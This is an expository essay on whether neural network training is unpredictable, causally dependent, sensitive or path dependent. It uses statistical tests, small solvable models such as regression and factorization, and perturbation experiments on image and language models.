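A mixing process is extremely sensitive to its early causes, but it is not path dependent in the long run, because the probabilities of later outcomes converge to the same values whatever happened early on. Early events can have a lasting effect on those probabilities only if something stops the mixing. In some of Werndl's examples, the possible states divide into separate regions, and the system moves chaotically within one region but never crosses into another. An event that determines the region then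 has a permanent effect, even though the details within the region remain unpredictable.

Training may also end before the past has become irrelevant. Werndl's result concerns the limit of infinite time and excludes motion that is settling toward a fixed point. A training run is finite, and developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end so that the weights settle. Evidence that training is chaotic therefore does not show whether it is path dependent, and researchers have to test for the two separately.

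### A test for each sense

Let $R$ be a recipe and Y an outcome at a chosen level of description. The unpredictability sense holds if

$$0 < P(Y \mid R) < 1$$

where the probability is taken over a stated range of seeds. One run that ends in Y and one that doesn't are enough to establish this. Unanimous results are weaker evidence. If all of 1,000 runs end in Y, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent (at 95 percent confidence).

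Causal dependence is a claim about single runs. The experimenter changes one condition $X$ from $x$ to $x'$, holds everything else fixed, including the seed, and checks whether the outcome changes:

$$Y(x,\omega) \neq Y(x',\omega)$$

Here $\omega$ stands for everything that stays fixed. Beatty complained in *Replaying Life's Tape* that altering the past of a deterministic world would take a miracle, but a programmer can alter the past of a training run by editing a line of code. The experimenter should first check that two unaltered runs match exactly, since otherwise the hardware could be causing any difference between the original and edited runs. The edit should also leave the run's random numbers unchanged. If it makes the program draw one extra random number, every later draw shifts by one, which in effect gives the run a new seed.

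Path dependence is a claim about distributions. Suppose that A and B are two stages of training that can come in either order, and C is a common final phase. Order matters if

$$P(Y \mid A, B, C) \neq P(Y \mid B, A, C)$$

Each side of this comparison requires many runs with different seeds. To test whether it matters *which* events occurred, the experimenter compares A-C with B-C instead.

The shared final phase keeps the experimenter from mistaking the effect of the latest event for a lasting effect of order. In an example from Wong, two mutations lead to an outcome with probability 0.27 in one order and 0.1 in the other, because the outcome is easy to reach from one of the mutations. The two histories end with different mutations, and the gap between the probabilities might close if both histories continued through the same long series of later events.

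### What the current state retains

How could the order of A and B still matter after C? Sevetlidis and Pavlidis observed that once a run's full state is known, its earlier history doesn't help to predict its next step.

In other words, the current state *screens off* the past. Franklin describes screening off as relevance that disappears: a fact bears on an outcome when taken alone, but makes no difference once some other fact is given. If $H$ is the history of a run up to time $t$ and $Z_t$ is its complete state at that time, then

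$$P(Y \mid Z_t, H) = P(Y \mid Z_t)$$

If $Z_t$ includes the random choices still to come, this probability is 0 or 1. If the experimenter draws those choices afresh, it may lie between 0 and 1. In both cases, the probability given $Z_t$ does not depend on earlier history, so the past can affect the rest of a run only through what the state retains. The order of A and B can matter only if the two orders produce different weights or buffers and C does not erase the difference.

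A coarse description of the state does not screen off the past in this way. Two networks with the same test score at the start of C may end up quite differently, and their histories could help predict which will end in Y, because the score leaves out nearly everything about their present state.

In the experiment where bacteria evolved to feed on citrate, Wong writes, the researchers froze samples of every population every 500 generations. Zachary Blount and colleagues thawed ancestors of the one successful population and let them evolve again many times. Ancestors from after about generation 20,000 repeatedly evolved the ability, while earlier ones never did. The early history affected the outcome through a rare mutation from around that time, which the genome had kept. Developers can similarly save copies of the training state, called *checkpoints*, and restart many runs from each one with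 new random choices to find out when Y became likely.

### Why one pair of runs is not enough

Suppose an experimenter trains one network in the order A-B-C and another in the order B-A-C, using the same seed, and only the A-B-C network ends in Y. This shows that the outcome causally depended on the order for that seed, but it doesn't show path dependence. In a chaotic process, almost any change could have switched the outcome, even one to the last digit of a single weight, so swapping the stages may have had no more effect than changing the seed.

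In *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, Park finds the same combination in the butterfly effect. A butterfly flaps its wings in Brazil, and a month later there is a tornado in Texas. In an otherwise identical world where the butterfly does not flap, there is no tornado. Yet the probability of a tornado is the same whether or not the butterfly flaps.

To show how both statements can be true, Park pictures two cookies full of sprinkles. Every point in one cookie is a precise way for the butterfly to flap, and every point in the other is a precise way for it not to. The sprinkles are the points that lead to a tornado. Both cookies have the same proportion of sprinkles, so flapping doesn't change the probability of a tornado. But the sprinkles are so small and thoroughly scattered that moving from any point to another, in the same cookie or the other one, can change whether a tornado happens. Park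 writes that altering an event in the distant past effectively "re-rolls the dice" for the present.

Suppose that Y has a probability of 60 percent in either order, and that swapping the stages only re-rolls the dice. The two networks in a pair will then disagree with probability

$$2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.48$$

Nearly half of such pairs would seem to show an effect of order, even though order doesn't change the probabilities. Nor does agreement within a pair show that order has no effect. If Y had a probability of 90 percent in one order and 60 percent in the other, two independent runs, one in each order, would still agree 58 percent of the time.

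### A thousand runs in each order

In a hypothetical experiment, networks learn to tell whether a number is divisible by 6. Stage A uses small numbers, stage B uses large ones, and stage C uses a mixture. Some networks learn solution S, which checks for divisibility by 2 and by 3 separately. The rest track the remainder on division by 6. The experimenter trains 1,000 networks with the stages in one order and 1,000 with them in another, using the same 1,000 seeds for both, and counts how many in each group learn S. The table gives three possible results.

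| Networks ending in S (A-B-C, then B-A-C) | Unpredictability, once the order is given | Path dependence through order | Seeds for which the order changes the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 60% | Yes | None detected | Between 0 and 800 |
| 90% and 10% | Yes | Yes | Between 800 and 1,000 |
| 100% and 0% | None detected | Yes | All 1,000 |

If 60 percent of runs reach S in each order, the seed matters and the order makes no visible difference to the probability of S. The order may still change individual results, but the experimenter has to compare the runs seed by seed to find out. Every seed could give the same solution in both orders, or as many as 800 seeds could switch, 400 in each direction. If a seed's result in one order is independent of its result in the other, about 480 will switch. Samples of this size could also easily miss a difference of less than about 4 percentage points,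 and order might affect some other outcome, such as which numbers the network gets wrong.

If 90 percent of seeds lead to S in the order A-B-C and 10 percent do in the order B-A-C, all three senses of contingency hold. Neither order guarantees S or rules it out, but S is much more likely in the first. The order also decides the outcome for most seeds. Out of 1,000 seeds, 900 lead to S in the first order and only 100 in the second, so at least 800 must lead to S only in the first.

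If S has a probability of 100 percent under one order and 0 percent under the other, the order alone appears to determine the solution. S is then path dependent and causally dependent on the order, but it is no longer unpredictable if the recipe specifies the order. If the recipe leaves the order to a coin toss, S has a probability of 50 percent and is unpredictable again.

These results would not establish sensitivity, because swapping two whole stages of training is a large change. A test of sensitivity would need a much smaller change, such as swapping two neighboring minibatches.

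### The laboratory that always uses seed 42

Suppose now that S has a probability of 60 percent in either order, and that a laboratory always trains in the order A-B-C, on deterministic software, with seed 42. Seed 42 happens to lead to S. Every network the laboratory trains from this recipe will end in S, and the staff may conclude that the recipe makes S inevitable. Bethard's survey of language-processing papers found that relying on one fixed seed is not unusual.

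Wong's distinction between trajectory propensity and counterfactual robustness explains what is wrong with the conclusion. The laboratory's habit is like the right-handed person's habit of releasing the marble on the right. It makes one course of events certain without making the outcome robust, since 40 percent of the other seeds would have led to the other solution. S has a probability of 1 over the laboratory's own runs and 0.6 over all seeds. Both figures are correct, but 0.6 is the relevant figure for another laboratory that uses the recipe with its own seed. If many laboratories habitually used seed 42, the probability of S over all runs actually carried out would be between 0.6 and 1.

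The laboratory can also be certain of the result only if nothing else changes. If training is chaotic, a software update that alters the rounding could in effect redraw the outcome at random, giving seed 42 about a 40 percent chance of leading to the other solution. If S then disappeared, the staff would probably blame the update. They would be right that S depended causally on the old software, but the update need not have made S any less likely across seeds.

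## Mathematical models: which kinds of contingency gradient descent can produce

The percentages in the divisibility example were made up. For some very small models, one can work out on paper where gradient descent ends from every possible starting point. In these models, training can be contingent in one sense but not another, and which senses apply often depends on the learning rate.

### A start that leaves a permanent mark

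Take a model with two weights that maps an input $(x_1, x_2)$ to $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Its only training example is the input (1, 1) with target 2. Any weights with $w_1 + w_2 = 2$ fit this example perfectly, so the solutions form a line.

With the loss $\tfrac12(w_1+w_2-2)^2$, both entries of the gradient equal $w_1+w_2-2$. Every step changes the two weights by the same amount, so $w_1 - w_2$ stays constant. A run that starts at (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), and a run that starts at (1, 0) ends at (1.5, 0.5). Both models output 2 on the training input, but the first outputs 1 on the new input (1, 0) and the second outputs 1.5.

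The prediction for (1, 0) causally depends on the start but is not sensitive to it. Each run ends at the solution nearest its start. The solutions form a line, and moving a point moves the nearest point on a line by no more than the same distance, so two starts 0.001 apart lead to solutions at most 0.001 apart. If each starting weight is drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, the predictions for (1, 0) from different seeds scatter around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.07. The recipe therefore does not determine this prediction, although every seed gives 2 for (1, 1).

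Azizan and Hassibi (2018), in *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent*, prove that the same holds for any linear regression with more weights than examples. Stochastic gradient descent ends at the solution nearest its start, whether it cycles through the examples or picks them at random. Their proof follows the distance from the current weights to an arbitrary solution $w$. If step $t$ uses example $x_t$ and the prediction error is $e_t$, then after $T$ steps

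$$\lVert w-w_0\rVert^2=\lVert w-w_T\rVert^2+\eta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(2-\eta\lVert x_t\rVert^2\right)e_t^2$$

The sum does not contain $w$, so the squared distance from the weights to every solution falls by the same amount. The solution nearest at the start is therefore still nearest at the end, when the weights have reached it. A different data order changes the errors $e_t$ but not which solution is nearest. The proof requires a learning rate below $2/\lVert x\rVert^2$ for every example $x$ and at least one solution that fits all the examples exactly.

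An earlier stage of training on *other* data does change the final weights. Suppose the model first learns to answer 3 to the input (1, 0), which moves its weights from (0, 0) to (3, 0). Training on the original example then moves them to (2.5, −0.5) instead of (1, 1). This is path dependence on which events occurred, and it remains however long the identical final phase lasts. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) explains that gradient descent does not change the part of the weights that has no effect on the model's outputs for the training data.

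A penalty on large weights removes the effect of the starting point. If the loss also includes $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(w_1^2+w_2^2)$, each step multiplies $w_1-w_2$ by $1-\eta\lambda$. With $\eta$ and $\lambda$ both 0.1, the difference halves every 69 steps, and all runs end at the same point, where both weights are about 0.95, like Beatty's marble at the bottom of the bowl. As the penalty shrinks toward zero, this end point approaches the smallest solution, here (1, 1), a limit that *Deep learning* (2021) describes for regression in general. But a weaker penalty takes longer to remove the difference. With $\lambda = 0.0001$, 90 percent of the initial difference remains after 10,000 steps.

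### Different weights, same function

In the regression example, different solutions gave different predictions. That is not true of a network that multiplies its input by one weight $u$ and then by another, $v$. If it has to learn to return its input unchanged, the loss is

$$\tfrac12(uv-1)^2$$

and the solutions include (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1), all of which compute exactly the same function. Mathematicians call this a factorization problem, because training looks for two factors of a given number.

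The gradient's entries are $(uv-1)v$ for $u$ and $(uv-1)u$ for $v$. In the limit of infinitely small steps, called *gradient flow*, the quantity $u^2-v^2$ stays constant. A run from (0.5, 0.5) ends at (1, 1), while one from about (1.94, 0) ends at (2, 0.5). The final weights depend on where the run started, but the function the network computes is the same. Someone could therefore calculate the starting value of $u^2-v^2$ from the final weights, but not from the network's outputs. Training first on a different target doesn't change $u^2-v^2$ either, so a later stage with target 1 ends at the same weights as it would have without the first stage.

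Steps of ordinary size weaken this trace. Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, calculates that each step multiplies $u^2-v^2$ by exactly $1-\eta^2(uv-1)^2$. At a learning rate of 0.1, the run from (1.94, 0) loses only about 1.6 percent of this quantity before the error disappears and the quantity stops shrinking. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) proves that in the matrix version of the problem, the corresponding quantity can also drift when the optimizer scales each weight's step separately, as Adam does.

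### Learning rates near the limit

With larger steps the same little problem becomes chaotic. Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, found the exact learning rate at which training stops working. For the loss above, with $s=u^2+v^2$ at the start, it is

$$\eta^*=\min\left\{1,\ \frac{8}{s+\sqrt{s^2-16(uv-1)}}\right\}$$

From almost every starting point, training reaches a solution if the learning rate is below a limit $\eta^*$ and doesn't if it is above. The limit is 1 when training starts at (0.5, 0.5) and about 0.42 when it starts at (3, 0).

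For a fixed learning rate, the starts that succeed fill a region with a smooth edge, apart from exceptions that a random draw has no chance of hitting. Liang and Montúfar prove that any circle around a point on this edge, however small, contains starts that lead to solutions of every possible size. It also contains starts that end at (0, 0), a *saddle point*, where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at a minimum.

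Many of those starts are again too rare to matter in practice, but a weaker result holds for a start drawn at random from the circle, which has a positive probability of ending with $u^2+v^2$ in any chosen interval between 2 and $2/\eta$. At a learning rate of 0.4, that range includes every solution from (1, 1) to about (2.19, 0.46). Shrinking the circle around the point does not narrow the range.

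The cause is that the update folds part of the space of weights over itself three times, much as List and Pivato's rule folds the interval from 0 to 1 over itself twice. When $u=v=x$, a step takes $x$ to $x-\eta x(x^2-1)$, which is cubic, so up to three different values of $x$ can lead to the same next value. Liang and Montúfar express the result as a *topological entropy* of at least log 3, which means roughly that the number of distinguishable trajectories of length $N$ grows at least as fast as $3^N$.

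This bound holds for every learning rate below 1 in this problem, including tiny ones at which ordinary runs behave regularly. At a learning rate of 0.01, chaotic trajectories still exist, but the edge of the region is about 20 units from the origin, where nobody would start. The sensitivity matters only for runs that begin near the edge, or equivalently, runs whose learning rate is close to the critical value for their starting point.

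This sensitivity also concerns the weights rather than the learned function. Every solution has $uv=1$, so a run near the edge learns the same function whichever solution it reaches. Adding a penalty on large weights leaves only two solutions. These are the same except that both signs are reversed, so they still compute one function. But the edge between starts that succeed and starts that diverge becomes a fractal, with an estimated dimension of 1.249 (a smooth curve has dimension 1). Specifying the start ten times more precisely then reduces the share of starts whose outcome is uncertain by a factor of only about 5.6. A tiny change in the start can therefore decide whether training works at all, and that difference shows up in the score.

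The penalty that removed regression's dependence on its starting point therefore makes factorization less predictable, though again only at large learning rates. With a penalty of $\lambda=0.1$ and a start at (3, 0), the theorems guarantee that gradient descent converges at learning rates below about 0.42, and that it converges to the nearer of the two solutions at rates below about 0.21. Liang and Montúfar saw similar fractal patterns in a small image classifier, which their proofs do not cover.

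### Chaos with and without lasting influence

Hofmann follows the case $u=v=x$ to learning rates above 1, where neither $x=1$ nor $x=-1$ is stable. Just above 1, $x$ alternates between two values. As the learning rate rises, it cycles through four values, then eight, and from about 1.30 it behaves chaotically, except in some ranges where it becomes periodic again.

Up to a learning rate of about 1.60, a run that starts with $x$ between 0 and 1 stays positive, so its sign is predictable even when its exact position is not. Above 1.60 it can cross to the negative side. At exactly 2, writing $x=\sqrt2\cos\theta$ shows that each step triples the angle $\theta$ and changes the sign of $x$'s new value, $-\sqrt2\cos3\theta$. Twenty steps magnify a small difference in $\theta$ about 3.5 billion times. Because the motion is mixing in Werndl's sense, knowing roughly where the run started then gives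 almost no help in predicting where it is.

Suppose a developer lowers the learning rate to 0.5 after a long chaotic phase, so that the weights settle at (1, 1) or (−1, −1). If the chaotic phase ran at 1.4, the sign of the start determines which point they reach, and all other information about the start is scrambled. If it ran at 2, the two outcomes are equally likely whatever the sign was, yet an early change in the last decimal place could switch the result of any single run. This second case corresponds to Park's butterfly.

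### The order of two batches

We can see the effect of data order by comparing a step on minibatch A followed by one on B with the same two steps in the opposite order. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients on each batch at the current weights $\theta$, and let $H_A$ and $H_B$ be the *Hessians*, the matrices of second derivatives, which give the change in each gradient when the weights move a little.

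A step on A takes the weights to $\theta-\eta g_A$. The gradient on B is now about $g_B-\eta H_Bg_A$, because the weights have moved. A step on B then gives

$$\theta_{AB}\approx\theta-\eta(g_A+g_B)+\eta^2H_Bg_A$$

Exchanging the letters gives the result of the opposite order, and subtracting leaves

$$\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}\approx\eta^2\left(H_Bg_A-H_Ag_B\right)$$

Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, proves that the error in this formula is of order $\eta^3$ when the losses are smooth enough. The larger movement, $-\eta(g_A+g_B)$, is the same whichever batch comes first. The results differ only because the first batch's update changes the point at which the second batch's gradient is measured.

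In the regression model, let A be the input (1, 1) with target 2 and B the input (1, 0) with target 1. Starting from weights (0, 0) with a learning rate of 0.1, training on A then B gives (0.28, 0.20), and training on B then A gives (0.29, 0.19). The difference, (−0.01, 0.01), matches the formula exactly. Only the weights (1, 1) fit both examples, so further training on both brings the two runs to those weights.

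Whether thousands of these small differences add up depends on their directions, as LeDoux (2026), an independent researcher, points out in *The Order Is The Message*. If they all point the same way, as they may when the data come in a fixed, structured order, the total grows in proportion to the number of steps. If random shuffling makes the directions random, the total grows only as the square root of the number of steps. After 10,000 steps, it would be 10,000 times a single difference in the first case and about 100 times in the second. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth makes each difference a hundred times smaller, but the run then needs about ten times as many steps, so even a consistent order has a tenth of the effect.

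This arithmetic assumes that later steps don't change earlier differences, but they often do. *How iteration composition influences convergence and stability in deep learning* (Dherin, Avelin and colleagues, 2025) analyzes training near a minimum where the loss curves upward in every direction. If the learning rate is small enough, each update there is a *contraction*, meaning that it multiplies the distance between any two settings of the weights by at most a fixed factor below 1. If that factor is 0.99, less than a ten-thousandth of an early difference remains after 1,000 steps.

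Recent batches still affect the weights. Suppose the regression model is trained on two contradictory examples, which pair the input (1, 1) with target 2 and with target 3. At a learning rate of 0.25, each step moves $w_1+w_2$ halfway to the current target. A run that alternates between the examples settles into a cycle, with $w_1+w_2$ at about 2.33 after target 2 and 2.67 after target 3. The last example always affects this sum, but an example from 20 steps ago has only about a millionth of its original influence. The difference $w_1-w_2$ stays at its starting value throughout.

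The order of examples has a lasting effect only if part of the difference it makes to the weights lies in a direction where the loss is flat, or if that difference sends the run toward another solution. Neither can happen in regression when some set of weights fits every example. Each step moves the weights only along the inputs in the data, so any difference between two orders lies in directions that the data constrain, and further training removes it. The order of the same examples therefore has no lasting effect, although the starting weights can. This guarantee does not hold in a network with nonlinear neurons, because the curvature of the loss changes as the weights change.

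Even there, *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) proves that the difference in the formula above cannot change a quantity that gradient flow on A and gradient flow on B both keep constant. In the factorization problem, $u^2-v^2$ is such a quantity, so the order of the batches does not affect it, up to terms of order $\eta^3$. The formula is also local. Sweeney uses it to predict which of two datasets a model should train on first, and the predictions get worse as the number of steps on each dataset grows.

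### How long a run takes to lose its past

Noise can remove traces of the initial weights that noiseless training would keep. Where the loss is flat, no gradient opposes the noise. Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, study networks in which some change to the weights never affects the loss, such as doubling $u$ and halving $v$. They prove that gradient noise pushes quantities like $u^2-v^2$ toward an equilibrium that does not depend on the initial weights. They also factorized matrices with and without minibatch noise, starting from the same weights. The noisy run ended at the predicted equilibrium, while the noiseless run ended an order of magnitude away.

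If the targets in the two-weight problem scatter around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the error never stays at zero. By Hofmann's formula, each step at a learning rate of 0.1 then removes on average at least 0.25 percent of $u^2-v^2$, so half of it is gone within about 280 steps. If the targets are exact, the noise vanishes once the network fits the data, and whatever remains of $u^2-v^2$ is permanent. Ziyin and colleagues consider this exception irrelevant to large language models, which are trained on far more text than they could fit perfectly.

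Moving between separate solutions takes much longer. A *basin of attraction* is the set of weights from which noiseless training leads to a given solution. To leave one, noise has to carry the weights uphill over a ridge. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*, calculate the average number of steps $\tau$ before a run first gets close to the lowest point of the whole loss:

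$$\mathbb{E}[\tau]\approx e^{E/\eta}$$

In the simplest case, $E$ is twice the height of the hardest climb divided by the variance of the noise. If $E=1$, the average wait is about 22,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 and 485 million at 0.05. Halving the learning rate or doubling the height squares the wait.

They tested this on a function of two variables with three basins in a row, the lowest on the left. For each learning rate, they started 500 runs in the middle basin. Some runs crossed directly to the left. Others first fell into the right-hand basin, which was deeper than the middle one, and had to climb out before crossing. The waiting times formed two clusters that roughly matched these routes, and the average waiting time grew with $1/\eta$ about as fast as the theory predicted. A chance early fall into the right-hand basin changed the probability of reaching the lowest basin by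 any given time.

Over unlimited time the accident makes no difference, because the noise in this theory never vanishes and every run eventually visits every basin. By David's long-run definition, such a process is not path dependent. But real training runs are finite. In a run of a million steps, nearly every run that enters a basin with an average wait of 22,000 steps will leave it, while about 99.8 percent of those that enter a basin with an average wait of 485 million steps will stay. The learning rate is also usually lowered toward the end of training, which makes the waits longer. An early event can therefore still affect the outcome of a real run if erasing it would take longer than the time left.

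Slow erasure can also occur without ridges. In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) study a linear model trained on several tasks in a repeating cycle. The weights approach the solution that fits all the tasks, but they may do so arbitrarily slowly. With two weights and two tasks whose lines of solutions cross at an angle of 1 degree, each cycle removes only 0.03 percent of the remaining distance to that solution, so 97 percent of the original distance is left after 100 cycles. The error on earlier tasks, however, falls at a guaranteed rate, so the starting point may have little visible effect on the error long before its effect on the weights has faded.

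### Very wide networks

Making a network wider can remove the seed's influence on what it learns. In a network whose output is a sum of contributions from $N$ hidden neurons with random initial weights, the contributions are as often negative as positive, so their sum is typically about $\sqrt N$ in size. The *mean-field* scaling divides this sum by $N$, so the initial output shrinks toward zero as the network gets wider. Each neuron is still random during training, but in a very wide network, averages over all the neurons are almost the same for every seed.

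Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, calculate that predictions from different random starts vary by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the network's width, so a network 100 times as wide has seed-to-seed differences a tenth as large. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) explains that in the infinite-width limit, neither the predictions nor the similarities between the network's internal responses to different inputs depend on the initial weights, though the individual weights still differ just as much from seed to seed.

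The result depends on the scaling. If the network divides by $\sqrt N$ instead, which gives the neural tangent kernel limit, its initial output stays random however wide it is. Training corrects this randomness on and near the training examples. *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (2019) shows that some of it survives elsewhere. Less remains when there are more training data. As in the two-weight regression, the network behaves like a linear model in this limit and keeps whatever part of its initial state the data do not constrain.

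Real networks also have a finite width. When Bordelon and Pehlevan trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, wider networks varied less. But finite width noticeably changed the speed of learning, even after they averaged over many networks. Their theory of the differences covers the random initial weights but not the random order of the data.

### From small models to large networks

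The table compares the models. "Weights only" means that the learned function is the same in every case.

| Model | Unpredictability (random start) | Causal dependence on the start | Sensitivity | Path dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression that can fit all its data, small steps | Yes, on inputs the data do not constrain | Yes, on the same inputs | No | Through an earlier stage on other data, not through the order of the same examples |
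| Regression with a weight penalty | No | No | No | No, once there has been time to forget |
| Factorization, infinitely small steps | Weights only | Weights only | No | No |
| Factorization near the critical learning rate | Weights; with a penalty, also whether training succeeds | The same | Yes | Not established |
| Factorization with $u=v$, learning rate 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, after many steps |
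| Noisy training with several basins | Yes, over a real run | Yes, over a real run | Near the ridges | Over a real run, not in the limit |
| Infinitely wide network, mean-field scaling | Weights only | Weights only | Not studied | Not studied |

None of these models can establish how often each kind of contingency occurs in a large network. The proofs of chaos are strongest for factorization, where all the solutions compute the same function. Two solutions of a large network can give different answers to new inputs, so a similar sensitivity there might change what the network does, or only its weights.

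The formulas also require numbers that nobody has for a large network, such as the heights of the ridges between its solutions. Rough estimates would not help much, because doubling the estimated height changes a predicted wait of 22,000 steps to one of 485 million.

Some of the behavior may not carry over to training on real data. Kalra, He and Barkeshli (2023), in *Universal Sharpness Dynamics in Neural Network Training*, found the same route to chaos, through cycles of two, four and eight, in a two-layer linear network trained on a single example and in realistic architectures trained on synthetic data. With real data, they found only a remnant of it.

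## Perturbation experiments: changing one small thing and training again

Nobody can solve the equations of training for a large network, but researchers can train it twice, changing one condition and keeping everything else fixed. Comparing the two runs tests causal dependence on that condition and, if the change is very small, sensitivity as well.

### One bit in one weight

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 with deterministic software. They then trained it again after moving one randomly chosen starting weight to the next number that the 32-bit format can represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch (a full pass through the training data), 2.33 points after two and 10.42 after three.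 The gap later shrank, and after 500 epochs the networks scored 90.0 and 90.12 percent.

The networks ended with similar scores but gave different answers on many test images. In 100 runs that each began with a one-bit change to a random weight, pairs of final networks disagreed on an average of 10.6 percent of the images. That is a lot, since two networks with this accuracy can disagree on at most about 20 percent. The figure was 10.7 percent for networks that started from entirely different random weights, 10.6 percent when only the data order changed, and 10.5 percent when the GPU was allowed to round unpredictably.

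Summers and Dinneen conclude that training itself is unstable. Anything that alters even one weight sets off the same divergence, so every source of randomness produces about the same amount of variation. On these measures, a one-bit change changed the results as much as a new seed did, which fits Park's image of re-rolling the dice.

The result also held for a small language model and for a larger classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. It did not hold for a linear model, where a one-bit change left every test prediction the same and the weights stayed close to those of the original run throughout training. Adding a single hidden layer made training unstable. The result held only partly for networks trained on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, where the one-bit change produced about half as much disagreement as new initial weights did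 (0.30 percent against 0.54 percent).

### When the outcome settles

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) had already asked how early in training the outcome is settled. They trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with its own data order and augmentation. Then they measured the barrier between the final networks, using the error rate instead of the loss, and called the original network stable if the error rose by less than 2 percentage points along the line between them.

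Every network except a small digit classifier was unstable when copied before the first training step. Networks midway along the line between the trained copies did no better than random guessing. But copies made later in training ended up in the same region of low loss. This happened from 3 percent of the way through training for ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, and from 20 percent for the larger ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

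Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, which could have produced the same pattern. To check, Frankle and colleagues trained each copy of two of the networks for a further full-length run, no matter how late it was made. The results did not change.

This finding is probably compatible with Summers and Dinneen's, which seems to contradict it, because the two concern different outcomes. Summers and Dinneen kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs and then let them differ, yet the final accuracies varied nearly as much as when the runs differed from the start. The variation shrank only gradually as they delayed the split further. But two networks can lie in the same region of low loss and still give different answers to particular images. Early training may determine the region, while the individual answers and the last few tenths of a percent of accuracy remain undetermined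 for much longer.

### Copy, perturb, continue

The copies of Frankle and colleagues received different noise at every step after the split, so the experiment could not reveal how much a single small change would do. Kwok and colleagues removed the noise. They train a network to step $t$, copy it, and add a small random vector $\varepsilon$ to the copy's weights:

$$\theta_t' = \theta_t + \sigma\varepsilon$$

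Here $\sigma$ is the size of the perturbation relative to the network's initial weights, so $\sigma = 0.01$ means about 1 percent of their size. Both copies then train to the end on the same examples in the same order, with the same augmentation and deterministic arithmetic. The researchers confirmed that two unperturbed copies stay identical. They tried perturbations in random directions and in the direction of one extra training step on a random minibatch.

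The main experiments used ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. A perturbation of 0.01 percent at the start of training reliably led to a large barrier between the final networks. The researchers then applied perturbations of the same relative size to fewer and fewer weights. Changing only one weight out of about a million was still enough to produce a large barrier, although the change was well below the noise that hardware introduces.

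The same perturbations produced much smaller barriers when applied 0.5 percent of the way through training, which is step 125 in a run of 25,000 steps. Halfway through, only a very large perturbation, about 10 percent of the size of the initial weights, left any barrier. At step 125 the learning rate is still rising from near zero, because the recipe warms it up over the first 2 percent of training. A network perturbed at step 0 and one perturbed at step 125 therefore go through nearly the same remaining training, including all the steps at high learning rates. The much larger barriers from perturbing at step 0 must come from the state of the network during those early steps.

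Reordering the neurons of one network to match the other's left the barriers just as high. Kwok and colleagues take this as a sign that the copies had learned different functions. The matching algorithm does not always find the best order, so a better one might lower the barriers. But in earlier work by others, the same kind of matching lowered the barriers between networks with unrelated initial weights, at least somewhat. The activations in the last block of layers also differed more in pairs with higher barriers. These results, along with the 10.6 percent disagreement that Summers and Dinneen measured in a similar network, make it unlikely that the barriers come only from differences in neuron order.

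Some recipes were less sensitive than others. A wider and shallower network helped, and so did a longer warm-up, but even the two together did not remove the barriers that came from perturbing the initial weights. (For batch size and weight decay, the main text and the appendix of the paper report opposite effects.)

### Networks that have already learned something

Developers often *pretrain* a network on a large general dataset and then *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on a narrower task. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were far less sensitive to perturbations than randomly initialized ones. In one experiment, they pretrained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. When fine-tuning started from late checkpoints, perturbations of up to 1 percent produced barriers of 0.00.

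The weights in that experiment behaved quite differently. The smallest perturbation, 0.001 percent at the start of fine-tuning, left the two final networks about 39 units apart, nearly as far as the roughly 40 units that followed a perturbation a thousand times larger. The exact weights were therefore still very sensitive, but the region in which training ended was not. Whether fine-tuning counts as sensitive depends on which of these one takes as the outcome.

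More pretraining did not always make fine-tuning more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned MultiBERT, a language model with published checkpoints, after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the five tasks, the checkpoint with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. OLMo, a larger language model, also became less stable in some cases after longer pretraining, when they fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems. They suggest that the models may have adapted too closely to their pretraining data and become brittle, but they did not test this explanation. Each of these results is an average of only two runs.

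### Is training chaotic?

Kwok and colleagues refer to the butterfly effect in their paper's title and call the early phase of training "chaotic". But sensitivity to small changes counts as chaos only if nearby runs separate exponentially.

Gradient descent can do this. Suppose two runs differ by a small amount in some direction, and the loss has curvature $h$ in that direction. One step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the difference by $1-\eta h$. At a learning rate of 0.1, a curvature of 5 halves the difference, while a curvature of 25 multiplies it by −1.5, so it flips sign and grows. Differences grow wherever the curvature is above $2/\eta$ or below zero. If growth wins out along the whole run, the distance $d$ between the two runs increases roughly as $e^{\Lambda t}$, where

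$$\Lambda = \frac{1}{\tau}\ln\frac{d(\tau)}{d(0)}$$

is the *Lyapunov exponent* measured over $\tau$ steps. A positive exponent means exponential separation. As *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains, a difference of size $\delta$ then reaches size one after about $\ln(1/\delta)/\Lambda$ steps.

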